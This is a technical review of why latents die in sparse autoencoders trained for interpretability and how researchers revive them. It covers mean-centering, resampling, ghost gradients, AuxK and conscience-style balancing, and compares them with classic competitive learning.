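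One remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, projects the starting weights onto the directions in which the data vary most. Together with a change to the optimizer, it reduced dead latents from 87% to below 1% in an SAE with about a million latents. On Evo1, the initialization helps only if all the latents start out in one or two directions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

These two sets of results are not fully consistent. Simon and colleagues find that centering alone is enough unless the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimension, and Wang and colleagues' 60% is far above that. But the percentages are not directly comparable, because Simon and colleagues compute effective rank from variances, while Wang and colleagues use their square roots. The SAE with a million latents was also far wider than those of Simon and colleagues. Because Wang and colleagues' encoder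 does not subtract a shared bias from the input, a large mean may also have contributed to their dead latents.

### Correlated atoms

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute dead latents in SAEs with an L1 penalty to correlations between dictionary atoms. In their argument, each input has a best sparse code for any fixed dictionary, and the encoder has to approximate that code with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. If two atoms are nearly parallel, a small change in the input can greatly change the best code.

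Suppose two atoms are 10° apart and the penalty is very small. Turning the input from one atom to the other moves it by 0.17, but moves the code from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41, which is eight times as far. For atoms 1° apart, the code moves 81 times as far as the input. An encoder needs large weights to follow such changes. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that gradient descent keeps the weights too small for this, and that training instead pushes the pre-activations of the unstable latents below zero. They prove that an additional penalty on squared activations limits the sensitivity of the best code. They do not prove that a sensitive code leads to dead latents, though this is plausible.

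Chaudhry and colleagues ran a controlled test on synthetic data built from 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions. Each atom mixes its own direction with one that all atoms share, and ρ sets the weight of the shared direction. Each input is the sum of 16 atoms with random coefficients between 1 and 3. TopK SAEs had few dead latents at ρ = 0, but at ρ = 0.9, 97.7% of latents were dead with k = 16 and 96.5% with k = 32. Their own SAE has no TopK step and combines the squared penalty with an L1 penalty that varies from latent to latent. About 41% of its latents were dead at both levels of sparsity.

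But raising ρ also creates a large mean, because all the coefficients are positive and their contributions along the shared direction add up instead of canceling. The published recipe implies that γ is about 0.1 at ρ = 0 and about 9 at ρ = 0.9. The SAEs started with a decoder bias of zero. For these settings, the formula of Simon and colleagues implies that about 95% of latents would start dead with k = 16 and about 92% with k = 32. Without TopK, only ReLU death applies, and the formula gives about 30% at any sparsity.

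This comparison is an inference from the two papers' equations, and its predictions are for the start of training, while the measurements were made after 50,000 steps. Still, the two are close enough that the mean might account for most of the effect. Repeating the experiment with the mean subtracted would settle whether it does.

The same paper reports results on real language models, again without countermeasures. On Pythia 70M, a small model, TopK left 2.3% of 4,096 latents dead at k = 16 and 13.9% at k = 32. On Llama 3.1 8B, with 131,072 latents, it left 88% dead at k = 32 and 80% at k = 128. The alternative SAE had 55% and 39% dead on Llama at similar sparsity, but its reconstructions were much worse. Latents can therefore die in large numbers on language models too, but these results don't show why, because the experiments did not vary the correlation between atoms while holding everything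 else fixed.

### Two features and one live latent

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that requires neither a large mean nor correlated atoms. In its smallest example, the only features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which occur one at a time and have equal weight in the loss. The SAE has two latents, no biases, and k = 1. Latent 1 has the encoder row (1, 1) and the decoder column (½, ½). All of latent 2's weights are zero.

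| Input | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction | Error vector | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | (½, ½) | (½, −½) | ½ |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | (½, ½) | (−½, ½) | ½ |

The total loss is 1, but it would be 0 with one latent for each feature. Gradient descent does not move the SAE toward that solution. The two error vectors cancel, so latent 1's decoder column stays where it is. Both error vectors are perpendicular to that column, so latent 1's encoder row doesn't change either. Latent 2 never wins, so it gets no gradient.

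This is the same situation as the stranded unit in competitive learning. Latent 1 corresponds to unit A, which sits halfway between its two clusters, and latent 2 corresponds to unit B. The point (½, ½) is the mean of the two inputs, so a k-means prototype that won both would also settle there, with the same total error of 1.

The SAE's trap is looser than that of k-means, however. If latent 1's decoder column is the best one for its encoder row, the loss is 1 for any direction between the two features, because two perpendicular inputs of equal weight have no leading eigenvector to hold the latent in place. Random fluctuations in training could therefore turn latent 1 toward (1, 0) until another latent with a small positive weight on (0, 1) wins that feature. If the features are less than 90° apart, latent 1 can't escape this way. At 60°, for example, the loss is lowest midway between the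 features, where it is 0.5, and it rises if latent 1 turns toward either one.

Tang and colleagues prove a general version. Every division of the features among the latents has a partial minimum with a loss above zero, provided that some encoder can produce the division and at least one latent gets two or more features. At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder, without changing the division, cannot lower the loss. Ten features can form groups in 115,975 ways, and only one keeps every feature separate. Not every grouping meets the theorem's conditions, but there are clearly many partial minima where training can get stuck.

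The theorem doesn't establish how often training ends up in one. It also assumes that features almost always occur alone and that the SAE has no biases. In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Tang and colleagues found that reinitializing dead latents led to a lower final loss. This fits their theory, but any theory in which dead latents waste capacity would predict the same.

### Deaths that begin during training

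Simon and colleagues describe dead latents in high-γ networks as "a geometry problem, not a training dynamics problem". They have good evidence for this when latents are dead before the first training step, but they also measured latents that die later.

| Activations and SAE | Dead at the start | Dead after training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold3, TopK, not centered | 98% | 98% |
| ESM3 layer 9, TopK, not centered | 98% | 83% |
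| Evo1, TopK, centered | 73% | 58% |
| ESM3 layer 24, TopK, centered | near 0% | near 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 layer 37, ReLU with a strong L1 penalty, centered | near 0% | about 80% |

The SAE in the last row, trained on an image generator, is the clearest exception. Centering left it with practically no dead latents at the start, but sparsity pressure then killed most of its latents. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also lists a strong sparsity penalty early in training as a reason latents die. The other two causes it lists, a poor starting position and a few latents that take over the common patterns, are familiar from competitive learning.

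The evidence that high learning rates kill latents is weaker. Simon and colleagues write that high learning rates can kill latents even after centering. But in the experiment they cite, fewer than 6% of the latents in centered SAEs were dead at every learning rate tested, over a hundredfold range.

Training can also make dead latents harder to revive. When the early winners' activations shrink and the bar for entering the top k drops, the same downward pressure pushes some other latents' pre-activations below zero on every input. These latents move from TopK death, which is relatively easy to reverse, to ReLU death, which only the slow bias can undo. On uncentered activations from the same layer of Stable Diffusion 3.5, TopK death fell by 79 percentage points during this phase while ReLU death rose by 76. The large mean comes from the data, but these changes during training made the latents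 much less likely to recover.

The optimizer can also kill latents, because a single win can move a rarely active latent too far. While a latent is inactive, Adam's running averages of its gradients and of their squares both decay toward zero. With the decay rates that Gao and colleagues use, 0.9 and 0.999, the first gradient after a long inactive period enters the two averages with weights of 0.1 and 0.001. The next step is therefore 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2, times the learning rate, compared with about one learning rate per step for a latent with a steady gradient. Even if the latent doesn't win again, it moves by about 32 times the learning rate in total before the average of its gradients fades.

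Simon and colleagues call this problem stale momentum. SparseAdam, a variant of Adam, avoids it by updating a latent's averages only when its gradient is nonzero. Wang and colleagues combined SparseAdam with their new initialization to get below 1% dead latents, so their result does not show that geometry alone was responsible.

Milder cases are harder to classify. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports about 20% dead latents in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, trained on the language models Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Constraining the SAE's weights during training reduced the share to nearly zero. This suggests that training is the cause, but it does not show when the latents would have died.

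A large mean cannot explain the dead latents in the 2-million-latent SAE on GPT-2 either, because Gao and colleagues initialized the bias at the geometric median. Chance is also an unlikely cause, since if latents won at random, each would be active about 150 times in 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues write that as SAEs get larger, a growing share of latents stops activating "at some point in training". Their tied initialization of the encoder and decoder was one of the two measures that most helped prevent this.

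The encoder's gradient suggests why latents that start out winning can die early in training, whatever the mean of the data. If a latent's decoder column is initialized independently of its encoder row, the column is nearly perpendicular to most of the inputs that the latent wins. The latent's activation then exceeds the input's projection onto the column, so each win weakens the latent's response. The latent survives only if its decoder column turns toward its inputs before its encoder row turns away from them. This explanation is an inference.

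Dead latents also recover more slowly in wider and sparser SAEs. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) trained TopK SAEs on a weather-forecasting network, with an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents. Dead latents took much longer to recover when k was small, especially in SAEs with many latents, and some of the sparsest SAEs never recovered all of them. This fits the expectation from competitive learning that idle units become more common as the number of units grows.

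Gao and colleagues report anecdotally that the number of dead latents fell when they lowered the learning rate late in training. Their standard method includes an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents directly, so the drop isn't clear evidence of unaided late recovery, which would count against the classic account. A simpler explanation is that latents die and revive throughout training, and smaller steps kill fewer of them.

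## How are dead latents revived, and how well does it work?

A dead latent gets no gradient, so ordinary training can bring it back only by accident. Researchers can move the latent to a place where it will win some inputs, or they can change the training rule so that latents also learn from inputs they lose. Versions of both repairs existed in competitive learning and vector quantization long before SAEs, and some of the old objections to them still apply.

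### Moving the latent

Bricken and colleagues call their method resampling. The appendix to their paper gives the procedure:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the latents that have not been active in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the SAE's loss on a random set of 819,200 inputs.
3. Give each input a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. For each dead latent, draw an input with these probabilities, scale it to length one and make it the latent's decoder column.
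5. Scale the same input to a fifth of the average length of the live latents' encoder rows, make it the latent's encoder row and set the encoder bias to zero.
6. Reset Adam's running averages for every weight and bias that changed.

With 8,192 activation vectors per step, a latent has to stay inactive on about 100 million vectors in a row before it qualifies for revival. The full run lasts a million steps, so the procedure does not revive latents that die in the last 900,000 steps.

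The short encoder row in step 5 keeps the new latent from disturbing the others. In the earlier example, a latent at (1, 0) reconstructs the input (0.8, 0.6) as (0.8, 0), with a squared error of 0.36. Resampling might put a dead latent at (0.8, 0.6). If its encoder row had length one, both latents would be active in a ReLU SAE, the reconstruction would overshoot to (1.6, 0.6), and the error would rise to 0.64. With a row a fifth as long, the new latent adds only (0.16, 0.12) and the error falls to 0.256.

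Bricken and colleagues found that resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents that were likely to be interpretable. Resampling also worked better than giving dead latents fresh random weights, so their new position matters. But each resampling caused a spike in the loss, and training diverged if they resampled too often.

A rough calculation suggests why. With a bias of zero, a new latent is weakly active on every input that has a positive projection onto it, which is about half of all inputs if the data are centered. If m new latents point in random directions in d dimensions, and live encoder rows have length one, the new latents together add about 0.2 × m/(2d) copies of the input to the reconstruction. In 512 dimensions, 5,120 new latents add a whole extra copy, and they would be only 4% of the latents in the widest SAE that Bricken and colleagues trained. Real resampled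 latents don't point in random directions, so this is only an inference about the size of the effect.

Adam may contribute too. Step 6 erases outdated gradients by resetting Adam's running averages to zero. But late in training, unless the program also restarts Adam's correction for zero starting values, the first update is still about three times the normal size, just as it would be if the averages had decayed to zero.

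### Four ways to choose the new position

The classical method closest to resampling is k-means++, which David Arthur and Sergei Vassilvitskii published in 2007 as a way to choose starting prototypes. It puts the first prototype on a random input, then adds the others one at a time, each on an input drawn with probability proportional to D², where D is the distance from the input to its nearest existing prototype. Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that the expected error is at most 8(ln K + 2) times the lowest possible error for K prototypes, even before any k-means updates.

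D² is the k-means loss on an input, so k-means++ draws inputs with probability proportional to their loss. Resampling draws them with probability proportional to the square of their loss, which is roughly the fourth power of the error distance if the L1 penalty is small.

Two other repair methods differ in how strongly they favor poorly represented inputs. K-SVD replaces an atom that few signals use with the signal that the dictionary represents worst. The VQ-VAE in Jukebox, OpenAI's 2020 music generator, resets a rarely used codebook entry to a random encoder output from the current batch. If 99 inputs had an error distance of 1 and a single outlier had a distance of 5, K-SVD's rule would always choose the outlier, while a uniform random choice like Jukebox's would choose it 1% of the time.

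| Repair | When it happens | Power of the error distance | Chance of choosing the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random restart (VQ-VAE) | When an entry's usage falls too low | 0 | 1% |
| k-means++ | Before training | 2 | 20% |
| Resampling (SAE) | At four fixed steps | 4 | 86% |
| Atom replacement (K-SVD) | Between rounds of training | No limit | 100% |

A high power places new latents where the error is largest, which helps if a cluster of inputs lacks a latent and hurts if the inputs are merely unusual. It also matters whether the probabilities are updated between draws. In k-means++ they are, so once the outlier has been chosen, its distance is zero and no later prototype can be placed on it. Resampling computes the probabilities once and then draws for every dead latent, so in this example about nine out of ten dead latents would end up on the same input. Resampling as published has no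 check for such duplicates, whereas K-SVD also replaces one of any two atoms that are nearly parallel.

The splitting method of Linde, Buzo and Gray avoids outliers because both copies start next to a prototype that already wins. This would work less well in an SAE where several latents win at once, since two nearly identical latents would tend to enter the top k together and reconstruct the same thing twice.

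With several winners, the input itself is also a questionable place for a new latent, because the live latents already reconstruct part of it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) draws inputs uniformly and points each dead latent along the residual, the part of the input that the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the example above, the residual direction is (0, 1), and latents at (1, 0) and (0, 1) can together reconstruct (0.8, 0.6) exactly. With k = 1, the latent at (0, 1) would score 0.6 and lose to the one at (1, 0), which scores 0.8, whereas a latent placed on the input would win and reconstruct it perfectly. The residual is therefore a better choice for an SAE with dozens of winners, while placing a prototype on an input makes sense in k-means, which has one winner per input.

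The same paper gives new encoder rows a length of 0.1. In a ReLU SAE, a short row makes resampling less disruptive and still lets the latent activate. In a TopK SAE, the latent has to outscore established latents whose rows may be many times as long, so it may never enter the top k and stay dead.

### Letting the losers learn

Rumelhart and Zipser's leaky learning changes the update rule instead of resetting units. The winner moves toward the input at the usual rate, and every loser moves toward it at a much lower rate.

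In the earlier example with clusters at 0 and 2, unit A had settled at about 1 and unit B was stuck at 10. If losing units learn at a rate of 0.001, B drifts toward the mean of the data. After about 1,500 inputs, B is closer to the cluster at 2 than A is, so it starts winning those inputs and moves there quickly. A then wins only the inputs at 0 and moves there.

DeSieno objected that moving the losers pulls them toward the overall mean. This did no harm in the example, because the mean happened to be close to where a unit was missing. If we add a third cluster at 10, with B on it, A still at 1 and a new unit C at 6, the mean of the data becomes 4. C drifts there and stops. A is closer than C to 0 and 2, and B is closer to 10, so C stays dead. Resampling would easily revive C, since all the error is on the inputs at 0 and 2 and C would move to one of them.

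Neighborhood methods let losers learn more selectively. In Teuvo Kohonen's self-organizing maps, from the early 1980s, the units sit on a grid, and the winner's neighbors on the grid move along with it. Neural gas, which Thomas Martinetz and Klaus Schulten introduced in 1991, drops the grid and ranks the units by their distance from the input:

Δwᵢ = η exp(−rᵢ/ℓ)(x − wᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the number of units closer to x than unit i, and ℓ sets the size of the neighborhood. If ℓ is 10, the closest unit moves at the full rate, the eleventh closest at 37% of it, and the fifty-first at less than 1%. At the start of training, ℓ is large, so nearly every unit gets pulled into the region of the data. It then shrinks until only the closest unit learns, and by then most units are the closest to some of the inputs.

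Lowering k during training has a similar effect in a k-sparse autoencoder. While k is large, almost every unit is sometimes among the winners. *KATE* (Chen and Zaki, 2017) describes this schedule as the remedy Makhzani and Frey suggested for dead units.

The formulas of Simon and colleagues give an estimate of how much a larger k can help when the data have a large mean. With 8,192 latents and γ = 8, raising k from 64 to 1,024 lowers the predicted share of latents that start out dead from 97% to 73%. No value of k brings the predicted share below 30%, which is the share with ReLU death.

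Chen and Zaki's own autoencoder gives losing units a gradient in another way. It adds up their activations, multiplies the sum by a constant α and adds the result to each winner. In one of Chen and Zaki's examples, a winner at 0.8 with losers at 0.2 and 0.1 becomes 0.8 + 0.3α. The losers receive a gradient because they now affect the output, and Chen and Zaki argue that this avoids dead units.

But the gradient reaches the losers only through the winners, and losers with the same sign all get the same error signal on a given input. They learn to boost whatever the winners are already doing. This is an inference from the update rule. It resembles DeSieno's objection, since in both cases the losers share a signal that does little to make them differ from one another.

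### Ghost gradients

A better signal for a dead latent would be the residual, the error that the live latents leave behind. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024) describes a method that uses this signal, called ghost gradients. It runs the SAE a second time with only the latents that have not been active for 2 million tokens. These latents use an exponential instead of ReLU, so a latent with pre-activation p and decoder column d contributes exp(p)d. The method rescales the sum of these contributions to half the length of the residual and measures its squared distance from the residual. It then rescales that distance to equal the ordinary reconstruction loss and adds it to the total loss. It treats both scale factors as constants when computing gradients.

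The exponential and its slope are always positive, so even a latent with a very negative pre-activation gets a gradient. Anthropic expected this gradient to push the dead latents' pre-activations up, because the dead latents' output is shorter than the residual.

This holds only if the output points roughly toward the residual. For a single dead latent and a residual r, the gradient raises p if d·r is greater than |r|/2, meaning the decoder column lies within 60° of the residual, and lowers p otherwise. A random column in hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to almost any residual, so the first update usually lowers a latent's pre-activation, and the column has to turn toward the residual before the pre-activation rises. With many dead latents, the condition applies to each latent's column and the part of the residual the others leave unexplained, but the order of events should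 be similar. Anthropic's account doesn't mention that the column must turn first, but this follows from the published formula.

In the first experiments, SAEs trained with ghost gradients had few dead latents, often none, and did at least as well as resampled SAEs with the same number of live latents. Training took about twice the computation, but Anthropic considered this worthwhile because more than half the latents in very large SAEs could be dead even with resampling.

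In a correction a month later, Anthropic reported a bug that had marked every latent as dead for the first part of training, so all of them received ghost gradients. Fixing the bug made the training loss worse. Anthropic also reported that ghost gradients were a big improvement on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones, and that it did not understand well when or why they help.

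The bug may have helped for the same reason that a shrinking neighborhood helps in neural gas. Every latent in the SAE learns at first, and later only the winners and the truly dead latents do, which is a crude version of a shrinking neighborhood. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation, though it would be easy to test by varying the length of the initial period.

By March 2024, after other bug fixes and changes to training, Anthropic no longer saw meaningful gains from several of its earlier improvements, apparently including ghost gradients. A later recipe on its Transformer Circuits Thread uses neither ghost gradients nor resampling, since less than 1% of latents are dead at the end of training. It raises the sparsity penalty λ from zero to its full value over the first 5% of training, which is the L1 counterpart of lowering k. Gao and colleagues also replaced resampling with a gradual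 increase in the penalty for their ReLU SAEs on GPT-4. Anthropic's recipe includes other changes, so it's not clear how much of the improvement comes from raising λ gradually.

### AuxK

The most common repair in TopK SAEs today is AuxK, an auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues modeled on ghost gradients. Let e = x − x̂ be the reconstruction error. Among the dead latents only, AuxK keeps the k_aux largest pre-activations and decodes them into an estimate ê of the error. The total loss becomes

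|x − x̂|² + α|e − ê|²

Gao and colleagues typically set α to 1/32 and k_aux to 512, a power of two near half the dimension of GPT-2's activations. They report that training is not very sensitive to either value, and that AuxK adds only about 10% to the computation because it reuses the encoder's output.

In effect, the dead latents form a second SAE, which receives the same inputs but is trained to reconstruct the first one's error. They compete only with each other. In an SAE with 2 million latents, 90% of them dead, each input trains 512 of the roughly 1.8 million dead latents. A batch of 131,072 tokens therefore provides about 37 updates per dead latent on average. These updates won't be evenly spread, but a latent that revives leaves the pool and makes room for others, somewhat as the reset in Carpenter and Grossberg's ART lets another unit become active.

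AuxK also avoids most of DeSieno's objection, because the dead latents learn from the error rather than the whole input. Once the SAE has learned its shared bias, the average error should be close to zero, so the dead latents have no common point to gather at. If the inputs have a large mean that the bias has not fully learned, the error still contains part of that mean, and AuxK will pull many dead latents toward it.

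Gao and colleagues combined AuxK with tied initialization in their largest SAE, and 7% of its 16 million latents, more than a million, were still dead at the end of training. In their tests on GPT-2, the number of dead latents rose early in training and then fell when they used either method or both. They lacked the computing power to train the largest SAE to convergence, so a longer run might have left fewer dead.

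More recent results vary a good deal. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs with 9,216 latents on text embeddings from a Gemini model, for use in medical search. Simon and colleagues tested AuxK on a middle layer of the protein model ESM3.

| Activations | k | Dead without AuxK | Dead with AuxK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini embeddings | 64 | 29% | 0.4% |
| Gemini embeddings | 128 | 14% | 2% |
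| ESM3, layer 24 | 64 | about 75% | about 25% |

The results on the Gemini embeddings come from three seeds per setting. With AuxK, the average numbers of dead latents were 38 and 184, with margins of error of 116 and 153. The apparent advantage of k = 64 could therefore be noise, but the drop in dead latents with AuxK is far too large for that.

Dead latents remain a problem in very sparse SAEs. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, the data needed to get 90% of latents active rose roughly as a power law as k fell. AuxK is still used in new designs, however. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts it to cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that reconstruct the outputs of several layers at once. In this version, dead latents from all the layers compete in one pool.

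### Latents that AuxK cannot reach

AuxK applies a ReLU to dead latents' pre-activations, so a dead latent with a negative pre-activation contributes nothing to ê and gets no gradient from the auxiliary loss either. AuxK can therefore help latents whose pre-activations are sometimes positive but never reach the top k, though not those whose pre-activations are negative on every input.

Simon and colleagues found that AuxK mainly reduced the number of always-negative latents, by preventing the shift from TopK death to ReLU death that occurs as the early winners shrink. On synthetic data with γ = 20 and without AuxK, one latent fell below zero for every two that escaped TopK death. AuxK almost eliminated this loss by giving vulnerable latents a gradient while they were still positive. At γ = 30, about as many latents fell below zero as escaped, with or without AuxK. AuxK also did not noticeably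 speed up the learning of the bias, which is the only way latents that start out negative can revive. On the worst networks in the study, at least 75% of latents remained dead.

One of their experiments is harder to reconcile with this account. On synthetic data with γ = 40, AuxK did bring the number of dead latents close to zero, after about 800,000 steps. Simon and colleagues attribute this to the gradient that AuxK gives to stuck latents. But their formula implies that 46% of latents start out negative on every input at γ = 40, and those latents get no such gradient, so something else must have revived them.

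In the auxiliary path, *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) uses a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant instead of setting them to zero, to give a gradient to latents that receive none under ReLU. In a synthetic check, these latents did receive a gradient, as the calculus predicts, but the check doesn't show that they recover.

They may not always do so, because a latent with a negative pre-activation now makes a negative contribution, and training can reduce the error by turning its decoder column away from the error and making the pre-activation even more negative. Ghost gradients avoid this by using an exponential, whose output is never negative. This is again an inference from the formulas. When a large mean causes the dead latents, mean-centering is simpler, and on ESM3 it worked better than AuxK.

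### Is a revived latent a useful one?

The usual test counts a latent as alive if it activates at least once in 10 million tokens. This is a low bar, because a latent that activates on average only once in 10 million tokens does almost nothing but still has a 63% chance of passing.

Latents of this kind are common. Bricken and colleagues measured each latent's density, the fraction of tokens on which it is active, and often found two separate groups. In one SAE, the denser group centered on about 1 in 100,000 and the other, which they call the ultralow density cluster, on about 1 in 10 million. Almost all the latents in the denser group were interpretable, and almost none in the ultralow density cluster were. More of the cluster's latents died with longer training, so many of them were probably already dying. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the cluster is an artifact of training.

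Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work and reported the results in a comment published with the paper. His SAE had no dead latents, but more than half of its latents were active on fewer than 1 in 10,000 tokens. Nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction, though their decoder columns differed. On one input, 95% of them were active at once. The same direction appeared with other random seeds, which Nanda took as a sign that it was a real property of the network. When he trained an SAE that could not use this direction, another cluster of latents formed around a different direction.

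In February 2024, Anthropic offered an explanation for the cluster. Its latents never learned a useful decoder direction, so whenever they are active, the gradient pushes their activation down. Some neurons in the underlying network are always close to zero, and after the SAE subtracts its shared bias, their inputs to the encoder are nearly constant. Putting weights of the opposite sign on these inputs has the same effect as lowering the latent's own bias. The gradient pushes all the useless latents toward these weights, and their other weights shrink toward zero, so their encoder rows end up pointing in the same direction.

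The cluster is nearly the opposite of what DeSieno described. Leaky learning pulls losing units toward the average input, while the L1 penalty pushes useless latents away from the constant part of the input. In both cases, the units lose their individual directions because they all respond to what the inputs have in common. This push away from the constant part also explains Nanda's result across seeds, since the constant part comes from the data and the bias and hardly depends on the starting weights. A direction can therefore recur in every run without representing a feature.

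Gao and colleagues found no second group of rarely active latents in their TopK SAEs. This fits Anthropic's explanation, because TopK has no L1 penalty. However, AuxK treats any latent that stays inactive for 10 million tokens as dead and starts training it again, so a group of rarely active latents would be unlikely to persist.

Many latents can still appear dead when an SAE is trained with an auxiliary loss. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that uses synthetic data with known features, tested two variants of TopK at an average of 15 active latents per input: BatchTopK, which selects the largest activations across a whole batch, and Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct each input from smaller subsets of their latents. Both had many apparently dead latents, Matryoshka SAEs especially. These latents were occasionally active, but far too rarely to show up in the test. The paper suggests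 that the SAEs had settled into poor local minima. An auxiliary loss designed for Matryoshka SAEs left fewer dead latents and produced better SAEs.

Reducing dead latents does not always improve an SAE's features. When Simon and colleagues rescaled each ESM3 activation vector to a standard length without centering the data across inputs, the share of dead latents fell from about 75% to about 20%, but the SAE detected fewer known biological concepts. Centering the data reduced dead latents and also improved concept detection.

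The best test is whether the additional latents match features known to exist. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), revised training recipes substantially improved the recovery of known features, including rare ones. The recipes for Matryoshka SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent, included resampling. They also changed the learning-rate schedule and the sparsity, so resampling may explain only part of the improvement. None of the revised recipes recovered the features as well as the paper's own method, BeFOND.

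## Can latents be made to share the work more evenly?

Resampling and auxiliary losses help latents that have already dropped out of the competition. An older approach adjusts the competition itself, so that units that rarely win get more chances and fewer drop out. DeSieno's conscience mechanism (1988) is the classic version, and Group Bias Adaptation (2025), a method for SAEs, has much in common with it. The two methods differ in how evenly they try to distribute wins among units. This matters because an equal distribution can raise the reconstruction error, and because some features are far more common than others.

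### DeSieno's conscience

In ordinary competitive learning, the unit nearest to an input both responds to it and learns from it. DeSieno lets these be two different units. With N units, each input x leads to four steps:

1. The unit nearest to x responds. Its output y is 1, and every other unit's output is 0.
2. Each unit's running win rate p moves slightly toward its output: p ← p + B(y − p).
3. Each unit gets a bias b = C(1/N − p), which is positive if the unit responds to less than an equal share of the inputs.
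4. The unit with the smallest |x − w|² − b learns from the input by the usual rule, Δw = A(x − w).

If C is zero, the same unit responds and learns, as in ordinary competitive learning.

Only the responses in step 1 count toward the win rate. When a unit learns because of its bias, its win rate therefore doesn't rise, and it keeps its advantage until it has moved close enough to some inputs to be the nearest unit.

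C determines how far a losing unit can be from an input and still win it, so C has to suit the scale of the data. In the earlier example, unit A had settled at 1, between clusters at 0 and 2, and unit B was stuck at 10. A wins every input, so its win rate approaches 1 while B's approaches 0, and their biases approach −C/2 and C/2. For the input 2, the squared distances are 1 for A and 64 for B, so B wins and learns only if C is greater than the difference, 63. With C at 10, the value in DeSieno's simulations, B would stay dead. That value was more than enough for DeSieno's inputs because they all lay between 0 and 1, where no squared distance is greater than 1.

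In the fifteen-unit simulations described earlier, ordinary learning at a rate of 0.03 had still not spread the units properly after 32,000 steps. With the conscience, they had about equal shares after 3,200. This is surprisingly fast, because DeSieno set B to 0.0001, and old wins take about 10,000 steps to fade from a running average that slow. The large C probably explains the speed. Each win lowers a unit's bias by about 0.001, and the average spacing between fifteen units on this line is 1/15, or 0.0044 when squared, so about five extra wins offset the squared spacing.

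The conscience also overcame the gap between 0.2 and 0.4. Ordinary learning had left a single unit to the left of the gap with 69% of the inputs. By DeSieno's formulas, that unit's handicap grows by about 0.0006 per step. After about 40 steps, a unit at 0.4 can learn from an input at 0.2, even though the left-hand unit is closer. With the inputs shared equally, about ten of the fifteen units then end up on the left.

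The shares never become exactly equal, because a unit has a bias only while its win rate differs from 1/N. DeSieno notes that even after long training, some bias remains against the units in dense regions. The win rates stay close to 1/N if C is large. In these simulations, a lasting bias of 0.01 requires a win rate that differs from 1/N by 0.001, or 1.5% of an equal share.

### Thresholds, counts and quotas

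DeSieno developed the conscience from the adjustable thresholds that Rumelhart and Zipser used in their letter experiments. They pictured a circle around each unit's weight vector. The circle grows a little whenever the unit loses and shrinks whenever it wins, and the unit whose circle is closest to the input wins. These changes accumulate until all units win equally often. Rumelhart and Zipser found that this worked about as well as leaky learning, but warned that it was harder to analyze and might distort what the units learn.

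Peter Földiák applied the idea to a network in which several units can be active at once. Földiák (1990), in *Forming sparse representations by local anti-Hebbian learning*, gave each unit a target firing rate. A unit's threshold rises when it fires more often than the target and falls when it fires less often. *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation*, which describes a more recent model of the visual cortex, writes such a rule as

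Δθ = η(average firing rate − target rate)

and limits the size of each change to keep the network stable.

When several units can be active at once, equal firing rates no longer rule out redundant units, since two could fire at the target rate on exactly the same inputs. Földiák's network therefore also strengthens the inhibition between units that fire together. An SAE has no such inhibition, but its latents share one reconstruction error, so learning a direction that another latent already reconstructs does little to reduce that error.

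Giving every unit the same target firing rate does not always make their actual rates equal. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, trained 1,536 units on patches of natural images with learning rules similar to Földiák's and one target rate for all. The units' average rates still varied widely, and the shape of their distribution depended on the contrast of the images used to measure them.

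Frequency-sensitive competitive learning, which Stanley Ahalt and colleagues published in 1990, replaces the bias with a multiplier. The winner is the unit with the smallest product of its distance to the input and the number of times it has won. If the distance is squared, unit B in the example above gets its first win once A has won more than 64 times. The method works at any scale of data and has no constant to set. But the counts never shrink, so the method reacts more slowly to changes the longer training has run.

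A similar multiplier, called boosting, appears in the k-winner networks of Subutai Ahmad and Luiz Scheinkman (2019). The network selects the k of n units with the highest scores, where a unit's score is its activation times exp(β(k/n − p)) and p is its running win rate. The winners then pass on their original activations. In a typical SAE, this would do little for latents that rarely win. With k = 32, 32,768 latents and β = 1.5, boosting raises the score of a latent that never wins by only 0.15%, while a latent that wins half the time loses about half its score. β would have to be in the hundreds or thousands to help rarely winning latents much.

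DeSieno's own formula is still in use. *Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Method using Hierarchical Competitive Learning* (Shinozaki, 2020) adds C(1/N − p) to each unit's score in an image-recognition network, with p measured on the current minibatch and C set to 5. The network learned its features without an error signal from the output. It did better on the ImageNet benchmark than earlier biologically motivated methods, but its top-five error was 74%, compared with 40% for a conventional network. The paper reports no run without the conscience, so the experiment doesn't show how much the conscience contributed.

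Large language models now use a method much like the conscience, but the purpose is to keep hardware busy. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If some experts get most of the tokens, the chips that hold the others sit idle. DeepSeek's V3 model balances the load by adding a bias to each expert's score. After each training step, the bias goes up by a small fixed amount if the expert received fewer tokens than average and down if it received more. The bias affects which experts the router selects, but not how much weight their outputs get.

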